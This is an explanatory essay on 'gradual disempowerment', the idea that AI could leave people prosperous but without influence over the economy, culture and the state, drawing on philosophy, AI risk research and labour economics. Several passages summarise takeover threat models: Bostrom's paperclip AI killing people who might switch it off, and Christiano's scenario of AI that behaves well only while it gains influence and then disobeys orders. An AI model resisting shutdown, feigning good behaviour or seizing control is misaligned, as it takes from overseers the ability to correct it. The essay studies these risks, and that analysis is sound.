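# How advanced AI could erode human agency and democracy without a catastrophe

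## What does it mean to prosper and still lose control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make people richer and healthier while they lose the ability to steer their own lives, their governments and the course of society. This is usually called gradual disempowerment, meaning that people lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI takes over their roles in them, without any sudden takeover. It requires no attack, and every system involved may work as its makers intended. Most writing on the dangers of AI concerns disasters instead, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to build a biological weapon, or an AI system deceiving its makers and then seizing power. Writers disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is, and about whether people who stayed comfortable would have lost anything worth keeping.

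An ordinary citizen might live in a rich country that AI systems largely run. An AI doctor finds her illnesses early and treats them well. She has a secure income, though she and most of her neighbours have no jobs. Every four years she votes in an honest election. But almost no decision depends on her. No firm relies on her work, ministers of either party adopt whatever budget the government's AI system recommends, and her own AI assistant chooses her news, her insurance and most of her shopping, usually to her satisfaction. Something seems to be missing from her life, but the everyday words for it ("control", "freedom", "power") don't distinguish between several things that a person can gain or lose separately.

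### Agency, autonomy, democratic control and meaningful choice

Agency is the ability to form aims of one's own and to affect what happens by acting on them. Suppose the citizen wants her town's bus route back. A generation earlier she might have collected signatures, pestered a councillor or started a minibus service with friends. Now a planning system sets the routes from travel data, and petitions do not affect them. Her wish for the bus is still entirely her own, but her agency has shrunk because she can bring about fewer things than she could have then.

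Autonomy means governing one's life by beliefs and values that are one's own, not the product of manipulation or coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act, whereas autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. Philosophers usually require that the person be competent, which includes rational thought and self-control, and that her desires be authentic, which many accounts take to mean that she can reflect on them and endorse them. A citizen could remain as able to act as ever and still lack authentic desires if her AI assistant had spent years nudging her towards opinions that suited the company behind it.

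Her sincere approval of the assistant would be weak evidence that she is autonomous, because manipulation that shaped her desires may also have shaped her judgement of them. Some philosophers therefore hold that autonomy depends on how a person came to have her values. An investigator who took this view would ask what the assistant had shown her and what it had left out. It is harder to settle whether people who knowingly choose to live under another's direction are autonomous. Some writers say they are not, however voluntary the choice. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this reserves the word "autonomous" for ways of life that a particular outlook already approves of.

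Democratic control is the power of citizens, as equals, to direct, contest and replace those who make binding decisions. A foreign engineer who settles in a rich autocracy may run a company, think for herself and choose her children's schools, yet have no say over the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy by a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage of a collective decision. Under this definition, the equality may be merely formal, as in one person, one vote, or it may be deeper and extend to the deliberation and coalition-building before the vote.

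A choice is meaningful when there are real alternatives, the chooser understands them, and the outcome depends on which one she picks. A citizen may have twelve health plans to choose from, but one AI system may prescribe the same treatment under all of them. Or the plans may differ in ways that no layperson could follow. In either case her choice of plan isn't meaningful, though she can still vote out the health minister, hold her own values and pursue projects elsewhere in her life.

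The four overlap at the extremes. Someone whose every aim came from a manipulator would have no agency, since agency requires aims of one's own, and someone with no meaningful choices would have little agency. In less extreme cases, each can change without the others, so evidence about one may not apply to the rest. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's opinions is evidence about autonomy, but very weak evidence about whether parliaments still decide anything.

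### Why wealth and control can come apart

A citizen's income is what she receives. Her control is the extent to which things would have gone differently had she wanted something else. Either can be high while the other is low. A child of wealthy parents receives a great deal but decides almost nothing, and a poor farmer with a plot of land and a seat on the village council may be in the opposite position.

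Money is arguably a kind of power. On some conceptions, freedom includes the resources to act on one's desires, and by that standard the citizen is freer than a poor person with the same rights, because she can travel, study, or move house. But she can only buy what is for sale, which hopefully excludes the law, and she has no control over whether next year's payment arrives.

Another objection is that ordinary people already control very little. One vote almost never decides a national election. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes complained in the seventeenth century that citizens of a democracy feel no responsibility for its laws because none of them makes a significant difference to the outcome. This seems right about individuals, but voters together do decide elections, and employers, tax offices and armies have so far relied on large numbers of people.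 The worry about AI is mainly that institutions will depend less on them. The citizen in the example has no less influence as a single voter than her grandmother had, but she and other citizens can change less by acting together.

The harm depends partly on how much influence people lose. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth and comfort but lose influence over the systems they live in, which is the citizen's situation. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Some evidence suggests that even relative disempowerment is unsafe, because influence protects material interests. After African Americans regained the vote in the United States in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy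 with a relatively free press, and attributed this to the incentives of politicians who face elections. Both findings concern human politicians who want to keep their jobs, so they apply to an AI-run administration only by analogy. Still, they give a reason to doubt that comfort without influence would last, since it would depend on whoever or whatever supplied it continuing to do so.

The example also depends on a gap between formal authority, the legal right to decide, and effective influence, the power to change the outcome. Britain's monarch must assent to every act of Parliament and has not refused since 1708. The monarch therefore has full formal authority but little influence over legislation. Voters could end up in a similar position. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Democratic control* (2013) offers a stricter test than the existence of elections. It argues that people control the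 state only insofar as they have an influence that is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and that pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, each person must have a share in the influence, it must not depend on anyone else's goodwill, and it must be effective. The citizen's ballot gives her a share, but it has no effect on the budget, since the same one passes whoever wins. She may well find that budget acceptable, and this is where the case misleads people most easily, because a government can do what its people want without their having caused it to.

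### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that people could be well looked after but unfree is much older than AI. The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville gave the classic account in 1840, in *Democracy in America*, where he described a kind of oppression he could find no word for. He wrote that the Roman emperors had used their unchecked power violently, but that most of private life lay beyond their reach. He thought democratic nations had more to fear from guardians than from tyrants. He imagined a power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" that would see to people's security, manage their main concerns and keep them in "perpetual childhood".

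Tocqueville thought elections would not cure this. Citizens would step out of their dependence "just long enough to select their master" before sinking back into it. He reasoned that great affairs of state come up rarely, while subjection in small matters presses on everyone every day, and that people who never manage small matters gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. They then choose their rulers badly, so the one power they kept becomes useless to them. He had no example of disuse having this effect, and wrote that his contemporaries would find no precedent in their memories. He expected a constitution that was republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else to collapse fairly soon, either into freer institutions or into the rule of a single master. He also much preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable one.

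Two decades later, John Stuart Mill made the hopeful side of the same argument. He thought that democracy tends to make people active and ready to stand up for themselves, because collective decisions depend on their input. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics think democratic politics harms citizens' characters.

In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers manufacture their subjects' wishes from the start, so nobody's faculties decay from disuse. Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, explains the system to an outsider called the Savage. People are safe, well off and never ill, and through conditioning "they never want what they can't get". A drug, soma, relieves any remaining distress. Mond cites two experiments. In the first, the Controllers gave Cyprus to 22,000 members of the highest caste, who were bred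 and conditioned to be capable of free choice and responsibility, and left them to govern themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had been killed, the survivors petitioned the Controllers to take the island back. In the second, the Controllers cut the working day in Ireland to four hours, which led to unrest and higher soma consumption. Huxley made these results up, so they prove nothing about real people, but they present the case for guardianship at full strength.

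In Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mond's subjects have lost nothing if the measure is satisfaction. When the Savage protests that easy pleasures have degraded a man, Mond replies that the man is perfect as a happy, hard-working consumer and that only some other standard could show a loss. Autonomy is such a standard, and these people fall far short of it because others installed the desires they act on. The Savage accepts that living by that standard would bring suffering and claims "the right to be unhappy", which Mond says includes cancer, hunger and typhoid. But self-government does not require these, and a rich society might in principle keep both its medicine and control over its own decisions.

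The physicist Max Tegmark imagined AI as humanity's guardian in *Life 3.0* (2017), a book that sketches twelve possible futures. Conn (2017) summarised each briefly in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "benevolent dictator" future, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Tegmark supposes that it has ended disease, poverty and crime and lets people move between sectors with different laws. Some are still unhappy because humans no longer help shape their collective future. The "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Its subjects would wrongly tell pollsters that they ran their own affairs, which suggests that surveys of how much control people feel cannot measure how much they have. The "zookeeper" keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and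 lament their fate. They presumably eat well enough, but they are completely disempowered because they can secure neither their food nor their freedom for themselves.

In all of these stories, somebody or something is in charge. In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a loss of control without a ruler and named it gradual disempowerment. A later conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is about what happens when AI improves by small steps and replaces human labour and thought throughout the economy, culture and the state. Explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken. So does a less visible safeguard, institutions' need for human participation, which is part of the reason they have tended to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues also argued, in six claims, that the process could end in existential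 catastrophe, a stronger conclusion than the citizen's story needs. By October 2026 the idea had reached general audiences through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

### AI agents in late 2026

Products now on sale partly explain the timing. The strongest AI models work as agents, meaning they carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Consumer versions have followed quickly. CBS News described new digital assistants arriving almost daily, and named Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Dots. According to Fortune ("OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", December 2026), Dots can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases through accounts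 the user connects. They have been available to subscribers who pay $20 a month since December 2.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half ("Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy", CNA, October 2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users the same month, according to its parent company, Alphabet ("Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says", PPC Land, October 2026). These figures don't measure how many decisions people have passed to the software, and someone who asks Gemini for a recipe has given up no control. But an assistant that chooses a person's insurance, which was speculative in the citizen's story, is now close to an ordinary purchase. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies were arguing in public over whether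 people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

Five mechanisms might lead from today's delegation to the citizen's position. In the economic one, firms no longer need human work. In the fiscal one, governments no longer need to tax that work. In the administrative one, officials keep their posts while AI systems make the decisions. In the cultural one, AI shapes what people believe and want. In the personal one, people who rely on AI get out of practice at judging for themselves.

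## How does this differ from catastrophe and extinction?

All five mechanisms could operate without any AI system seizing power. In the best-known stories of AI disaster, an AI system does seize power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, whose makers ask it to produce as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips. Such a machine is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its makers wanted.

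In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this kind of danger decisive, because one abrupt event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The paper's other type is accumulative risk, in which smaller AI-driven harms wear down a society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The citizen who lives well in a country she cannot steer fits neither description, because her society has not gone through an abrupt event or a collapse.

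| | Sudden AI takeover | Accumulating harms that end in collapse | Prosperous loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Abrupt | Years of damage, then a rapid collapse | Gradual, over a few years or several decades |
| Does anyone intend it? | The AI may; its makers do not | Nobody intends the collapse, though people intend some of the harms | Nobody needs to |
| Must an individual AI be misaligned? | Yes | No, since misuse and ordinary faults can be enough | No |
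| People's material condition | Death or helplessness | Worsens, then collapses | Stays good or improves, at least at first |
| Does a visible event mark it? | Yes | Yes, the trigger and the collapse | No |
| Can people reverse it? | No | The early harms, yes; the collapse, no | At first, yes; later, perhaps not |

Several writers think that the situation in the last column would not last, and that it would end in deprivation or death.

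### Slow failures that end badly

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake video and tailored propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust the news, governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

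Some of the early stages of Kasirzadeh's scenario resemble gradual disempowerment. But many people in it are in trouble well before the catastrophe, and the survivors could name the day it happened. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that today's societies are much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

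Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an earlier story of slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to make society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, but to help much less with the goals people care about. It is easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether they should, to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. In his story, people notice these gaps and correct the measures for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct through reasoning, and the police, for example, keep complaints down by hiding their failures and manipulating citizens.

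Christiano described a scenario close to the citizen's story, which he called "going out with a whimper". He thought that people "really will be getting richer for a while" and that the well-informed would disagree in good faith about whether things were going well. There might be no moment when everyone recognised that things had gone wrong. A state that tried to stop would fall behind economically and militarily.

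The post also describes a "bang", in which training might accidentally produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that is the best way to get it. During a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems then fail together and people cannot regain control. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order one day and found that the machines did not carry it out.

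Both versions assume that researchers fail to solve what Christiano calls intent alignment, which roughly means building AI that tries to do what its users want. One commenter on the post complained that its phrasing misleads readers. The commenter argued that if AI systems end up in charge against people's wishes, the armies that matter must be robotic by then, so the story includes a military defeat that the post barely mentions. This seems right about how the story ends, but it applies less to the early years, when people hand over each task willingly.

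### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not assume that the individual AI systems are misaligned. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. Two things keep these systems roughly in line with people's wishes. People exert explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They also exert implicit control, because the systems need human work and thought in order to function.
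3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A company can use its profits to change the law, for example, and then profit from the change.
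6. If the systems increasingly fail people, especially all at once, humans will probably end up disempowered, meaning unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument depends on implicit control. Someone buying coffee has a little explicit control over the coffee trade because she can choose a brand that treats its growers well. Her implicit control is larger and harder to see. Coffee companies need farmers, drivers and baristas, so they have to pay them, and other firms then compete to sell those workers what they want. Nobody designed this as a safeguard. Governments face a similar constraint because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people underrate implicit control because they have never seen a society without it.

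Dependence on human work has always been a weak protection. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and so had a reason to keep them alive, but gave them almost no say. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, makes a similar point about dictators, who have had to keep their subjects able to work and fight. Mowshowitz accepts all six claims but finds the first too generous, because institutions often serve people badly even now. The argument still holds, because it requires only the weaker premise that human work has limited how badly institutions can treat people.

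Some of the claims are more secure than others. Historians can check how institutions behaved when they needed people more or less than they do today, but nobody can yet test the sixth claim's forecast of disempowerment, which depends partly on whether people would respond in time.

### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Suppose three grocery companies each tell an AI system to raise profits within the law. One company insists that a manager approve every contract. Its rivals don't, so they move faster and charge less, and before long the cautious company drops its rule. A legislator then proposes a bill to require approval. The companies' AI systems, asked to protect the business, write good arguments against the bill. The finance ministry's system, asked how to keep food cheap, advises against it too.

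Every system has done what its user wanted and would stop if told to. Yet the managers have lost their say over what the industry buys. Nobody asked for this, and a company that gave its managers back their say would bear the cost alone. Similarly, drivers in a traffic jam each control their own car, but none of them can clear the road.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that drift of this kind could happen across a whole civilisation while each AI follows its instructions correctly. Mowshowitz points out that the AI systems need not misunderstand anyone, revolt or collude. But he thinks the argument needs a seventh premise, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without supervision because owners who don't will lose to those who do.

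A society may be unable to switch off millions of obedient AIs, even if each owner can switch off their own. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI system as a whole could stop them from reversing course. Obedient AIs wouldn't resist, but the lack of alternatives may be enough to prevent a shutdown, just as no country today could give up electricity.

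People with obedient AI would have one advantage over drivers in a traffic jam, since they could ask it where things were heading and how to agree on a way out. They might still fail to agree. Even so, several critics find the argument much weaker without misaligned AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that all humans could lose power even if the technical problem were solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A reader's reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong also finds the argument about concentrated power more robust. By Mowshowitz's account, the economist Tyler Cowen's objections rest on the idea that humans will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replies that many people will choose to make their AI systems fully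 autonomous.

If the critics are right, the people who own or command the machines keep control. A government might still seek a remedy by taxing, suing or persuading a few hundred owners, but citizens would have no more say under those owners than if no human were in charge.

### Is a comfortable loss of control a catastrophe?

Not everyone would call the citizen's situation "non-catastrophic". Kulveit and colleagues would call it catastrophic if it were worldwide and permanent. They argue that even if people stayed as well off as they are now, humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential, because it could no longer direct resources towards goals it had chosen.

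This follows a usage of "existential catastrophe" that covers more than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out the two main definitions. Bostrom's includes the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, names three forms this could take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Most inhabitants of such a dystopia may even want it, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

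These definitions can therefore include a comfortable dystopia, but they don't settle whether the citizen lives in one. Greaves suggests defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. On most views, the lives of healthy and contented people have a good deal of value, and few people would say that the citizen's world was nearly as bad as a world with nobody in it. Someone might if she thought that self-government mattered enormously, or that a free humanity would have built something incomparably better.

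Greaves also observes that, from an impartial point of view, replacing humans with AI need not be a catastrophe, provided that the AI has the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable probably cares about something besides total welfare, such as human beings in particular or who is in charge. Much of the disagreement over the word "catastrophe" seems to be about these values, and forecasts of AI progress cannot resolve it.

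A separate difficulty is how permanent a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future could still happen, so a definition that considered only the best case would not count this as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore prefers to understand potential as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On this reading, a slow loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if recovery were possible, as long as recovery was unlikely and the probable futures were bad enough.

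A failure-mode analysis from October 2026 treats the prosperous case as an outcome of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and say that people could suffer the last of these while remaining numerous and prosperous. They also split the probability in two. Let E mean that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, and let C mean that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Then

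P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment without a disaster belongs in the last term. If an analyst estimates existential risk by considering only how likely a catastrophe is and whether humanity would recover, they in effect set that term to zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki put no number on the risk, and they set a demanding standard of proof. In their account, people transfer important decisions to AI, their influence shrinks, they lose every realistic means of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence that people delegate decisions to AI supports only the first step. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will lose it forever, and the two can differ widely. The citizen has very little influence, but her story doesn't show whether an angry electorate could restore it next year.

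### From losing influence to losing necessities

Kulveit and colleagues also think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because it would be global and permanent, and people need substantial resources to flourish. Others are more pessimistic. Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long, and quotes a forecaster who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but extinction only after ten to twenty, because robotics is hard. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to its extinction. Critch thought the last people would most probably die between 2040 and 2050.

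These forecasts depend on relative disempowerment becoming absolute, but a shrinking share of the economy isn't enough to cause absolute disempowerment. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would have ten times as much as before. They would end up hungry only if they lost access to something that growth can't increase.

Land is the clearest candidate for a necessity that could stay scarce. Factories can make more medicine, but the supply of land is limited, and farming already uses a large part of the world's habitable land. If all habitable land were auctioned, people with 1% of the world's purchasing power could buy roughly 1% of it, however cheap medicine was. Energy and raw materials are less strictly limited but could be scarce for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop supplying human customers if they made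 up a tiny part of demand, making some necessities unavailable. Entertainment and mood-improving drugs might still be abundant.

But landowners do not have to bid for land they already own. They lose it if they sell or if the law stops protecting them, so competition for resources would probably have to coincide with a loss of legal protection to dispossess them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered in 2018 that competition from AI might make necessities unaffordable and also leave humans too weak to defend their property rights. A land tax based on what AI companies were willing to pay would force most owners to sell, even without the abolition of property. People who own no land are more vulnerable, since they would rely on payments from a state that no longer needed them.

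A further premise is that nobody with power would step in. In an economy a thousand times larger, feeding everyone should cost a very small part of total output, unless land had become extremely expensive. A government, a rich owner or an AI system with even slight concern for people could pay for it. Mass deprivation therefore requires indifference, hostility, or competition so severe that nobody can spare even that small amount. Misalignment matters more here than it did earlier, because obedient AI systems could plausibly take control away from people without starving them. At least some users would tell their systems to keep people fed.

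A society might then stop halfway, with people losing their influence but keeping their income and property. Pensioners already live on savings and state payments without working, and the law protects what they own. But pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old. People without influence would need another kind of protection. Property law might give them some, because AI-run companies would rely on it for their own contracts and would hesitate to undermine it. This may not be enough, since states have often taken one group's property while respecting everyone else's.

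Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example suggests that owning capital does not preserve influence, but it also counts against the gloomier forecasts, since many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations after losing their dominance. However, they shared a country and its laws with the people who displaced them, and often married them.

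In the same paper, Kulveit and colleagues give a less comforting example of relative disempowerment, the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists now combine traditional methods with modern tools, and Indigenous cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but these peoples remain marginal within the states around them. They reached this position after conquest, epidemics and the loss of most of their land, so for many of them absolute disempowerment came first. They also regained some rights through lawsuits and protests, in states whose courts and governments were still made up of human beings.

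A halfway society would be more likely to last if people wrote its protections into law, and into the AI systems that enforced the law, while institutions still needed people. But at that stage most people might be getting richer and see little reason to ask for these protections.

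## How could an economy grow while people lose influence over it?

Most people influence the economy by working and shopping. Suppose shoppers in one city start buying more oat milk. Supermarkets sell out and order more, dairies convert some of their machines, and farmers sow oats on former pasture. The shoppers can redirect land and machinery without a vote or an order because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. This influence is very unequal, since someone who spends ten times as much has roughly ten times the say, but almost everybody has some.

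People also put deliberate pressure on businesses. Workers strike, customers boycott, and some people refuse jobs in industries they dislike, so a tobacco company may have to pay more for good staff. These tactics work only if the people who use them are hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers, unions would lose leverage, and consumers would have comparatively less money to withhold.

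In their baseline for the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, with some overlap because wages pay for much of the spending. They describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century, but the official figures no longer support this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That series covers businesses outside farming, so its level isn't directly comparable with the 60%, but it used to be much higher. It held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives 63.9% for the start of 2000.

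AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so the largest drop ended more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), says that the recent gains in productivity also predate AI.

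Consumer spending did not fall with the labour share. Kulveit and colleagues call it fairly stable, and their figure of 70% is from 2024, after most of the labour share's decline. Households presumably paid for more of their purchases with dividends, pensions, state benefits or borrowing. People can therefore keep their influence as customers, at least for a while, as their influence as workers shrinks.

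### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An economy produces 100 units of output a year, and then AI raises this to 1,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Dividends and transfers to households | 10 | 150 |
| Household spending | 70 | 200 |
| Spending by firms and government | 30 | 800 |
| Households' share of all spending | 70% | 20% |

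If prices have not changed, people can buy nearly three times as much as before, so by most ordinary measures they are much better off. But their share of total spending has fallen from 70% to 20%, and a firm that wants to grow now does better by selling chips or power stations to other firms. A boycott by every household would once have threatened most of the economy, but most firms could now survive it.

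If wages fell from 60% of output to 5%, strikes would probably weaken too, although labour's share of output is a poor measure of strike power. Air traffic controllers, for example, earn a tiny part of national income but can close a country's airspace by striking. A few workers whose tasks no machine could do might keep a great deal of leverage, but most people would not have such jobs.

The 800 units that firms and governments spend may still serve people. A power station built this year can heat homes for decades, and governments fund schools and hospitals. Chinese households have accounted for only about 40% of their country's spending for years, yet their living standards have risen very quickly.

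Whether people have lost influence depends on who decides how to spend the 800. Suppose every household owns an equal stake in the firms, and shareholders can order the managers to build fewer data centres and pay out more. Then household spending is a low share of the economy because people chose to invest, and they could reverse that choice next year. If a hundred families own the firms, those families have the influence, even though everyone else receives a comfortable allowance. If the firms own one another and AI managers reinvest every profit, it is hard to name anyone who decides how the money is spent. Households spend 200 in all three cases, so consumer spending figures can't show which case applies.

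### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In the example, wages fall even though output grows tenfold. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) shows how this could happen with a machine that substitutes perfectly for a worker. In the short run, each extra machine adds to output but also makes labour more plentiful, which lowers wages and shifts income to the owners of existing capital. In the long run, firms can build more machines whenever they need more labour. Growth is then limited by something nobody can make more of, such as land, and the owners of that scarce thing collect all the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think workers' losses are inevitable, because a government can tax land without reducing the amount of it and use the money to compensate workers.

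Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow wages on the way to full automation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task humans can.) They divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder and harder tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. With the degree of dependence that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

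Y = A / (f²/K + (1 − f)²/L)

as long as people do only the tasks that machines cannot. Here f is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of machinery, L is the amount of labour and A is general productivity. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output. The table below applies the formula to the paper's starting values (K = 4.6, L = 1, A = 0.5) and keeps the amount of machinery fixed as f rises.

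| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 91% |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Wages rise at first because automation frees people for the tasks that are slowing everything else down. If machines take over a builder's paperwork, she spends the day building, and an hour of her time produces more house. Beyond about 82% automation, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can use, so some of them have to do work that machines can also do, and their pay falls to what a machine earns for it. In this version of the model, labour's share of output falls in every row, including those where wages are still rising.

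In reality, firms would also build more machinery, which raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and investment. If automation removes 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output and wages both grow at roughly 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation arrives, while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

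In the model, human work keeps its value if people never run out of tasks that machines can't do and automation isn't too fast. With the paper's parameter values, wages eventually collapse if the human-only share of tasks keeps shrinking by more than 18% a year. At rates between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing and labour's share of income approaches 100%, because the few tasks left to people limit total output. I would not rely on the percentages, since nobody has measured how hard the remaining tasks are.

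Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of them, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation has a similar effect, but the economy forgoes a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it. Scarce raw materials make things worse for workers. If minerals earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow pace of automation. Faster scientific progress can raise wages again after a collapse, though labour's share of output continues to decline.

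Average wages can also be misleading. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of top workers earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine earns. The labour share might then look healthy even though most people have lost their influence as workers.

An even more important simplification in the main model is that a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines, so when wages collapse, it receives the money as profit instead. Real people who own little besides their ability to work would have no such protection. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a forecast by Matthew Barnett, who guessed a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

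### What has AI done to jobs so far?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, looked for early signs in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, according to *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) by the payroll trade body GPA. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, and employment grew even in the occupations most exposed to AI.

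Young workers did worse, with Brynjolfsson and colleagues finding a 19% employment gap for young people in highly exposed jobs. An earlier version of the study, which looked at ages 22 to 25, put the gap at 16%. These figures are relative, so they don't mean that a fifth of these workers were dismissed. Firms could produce the same gap by hiring fewer beginners. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

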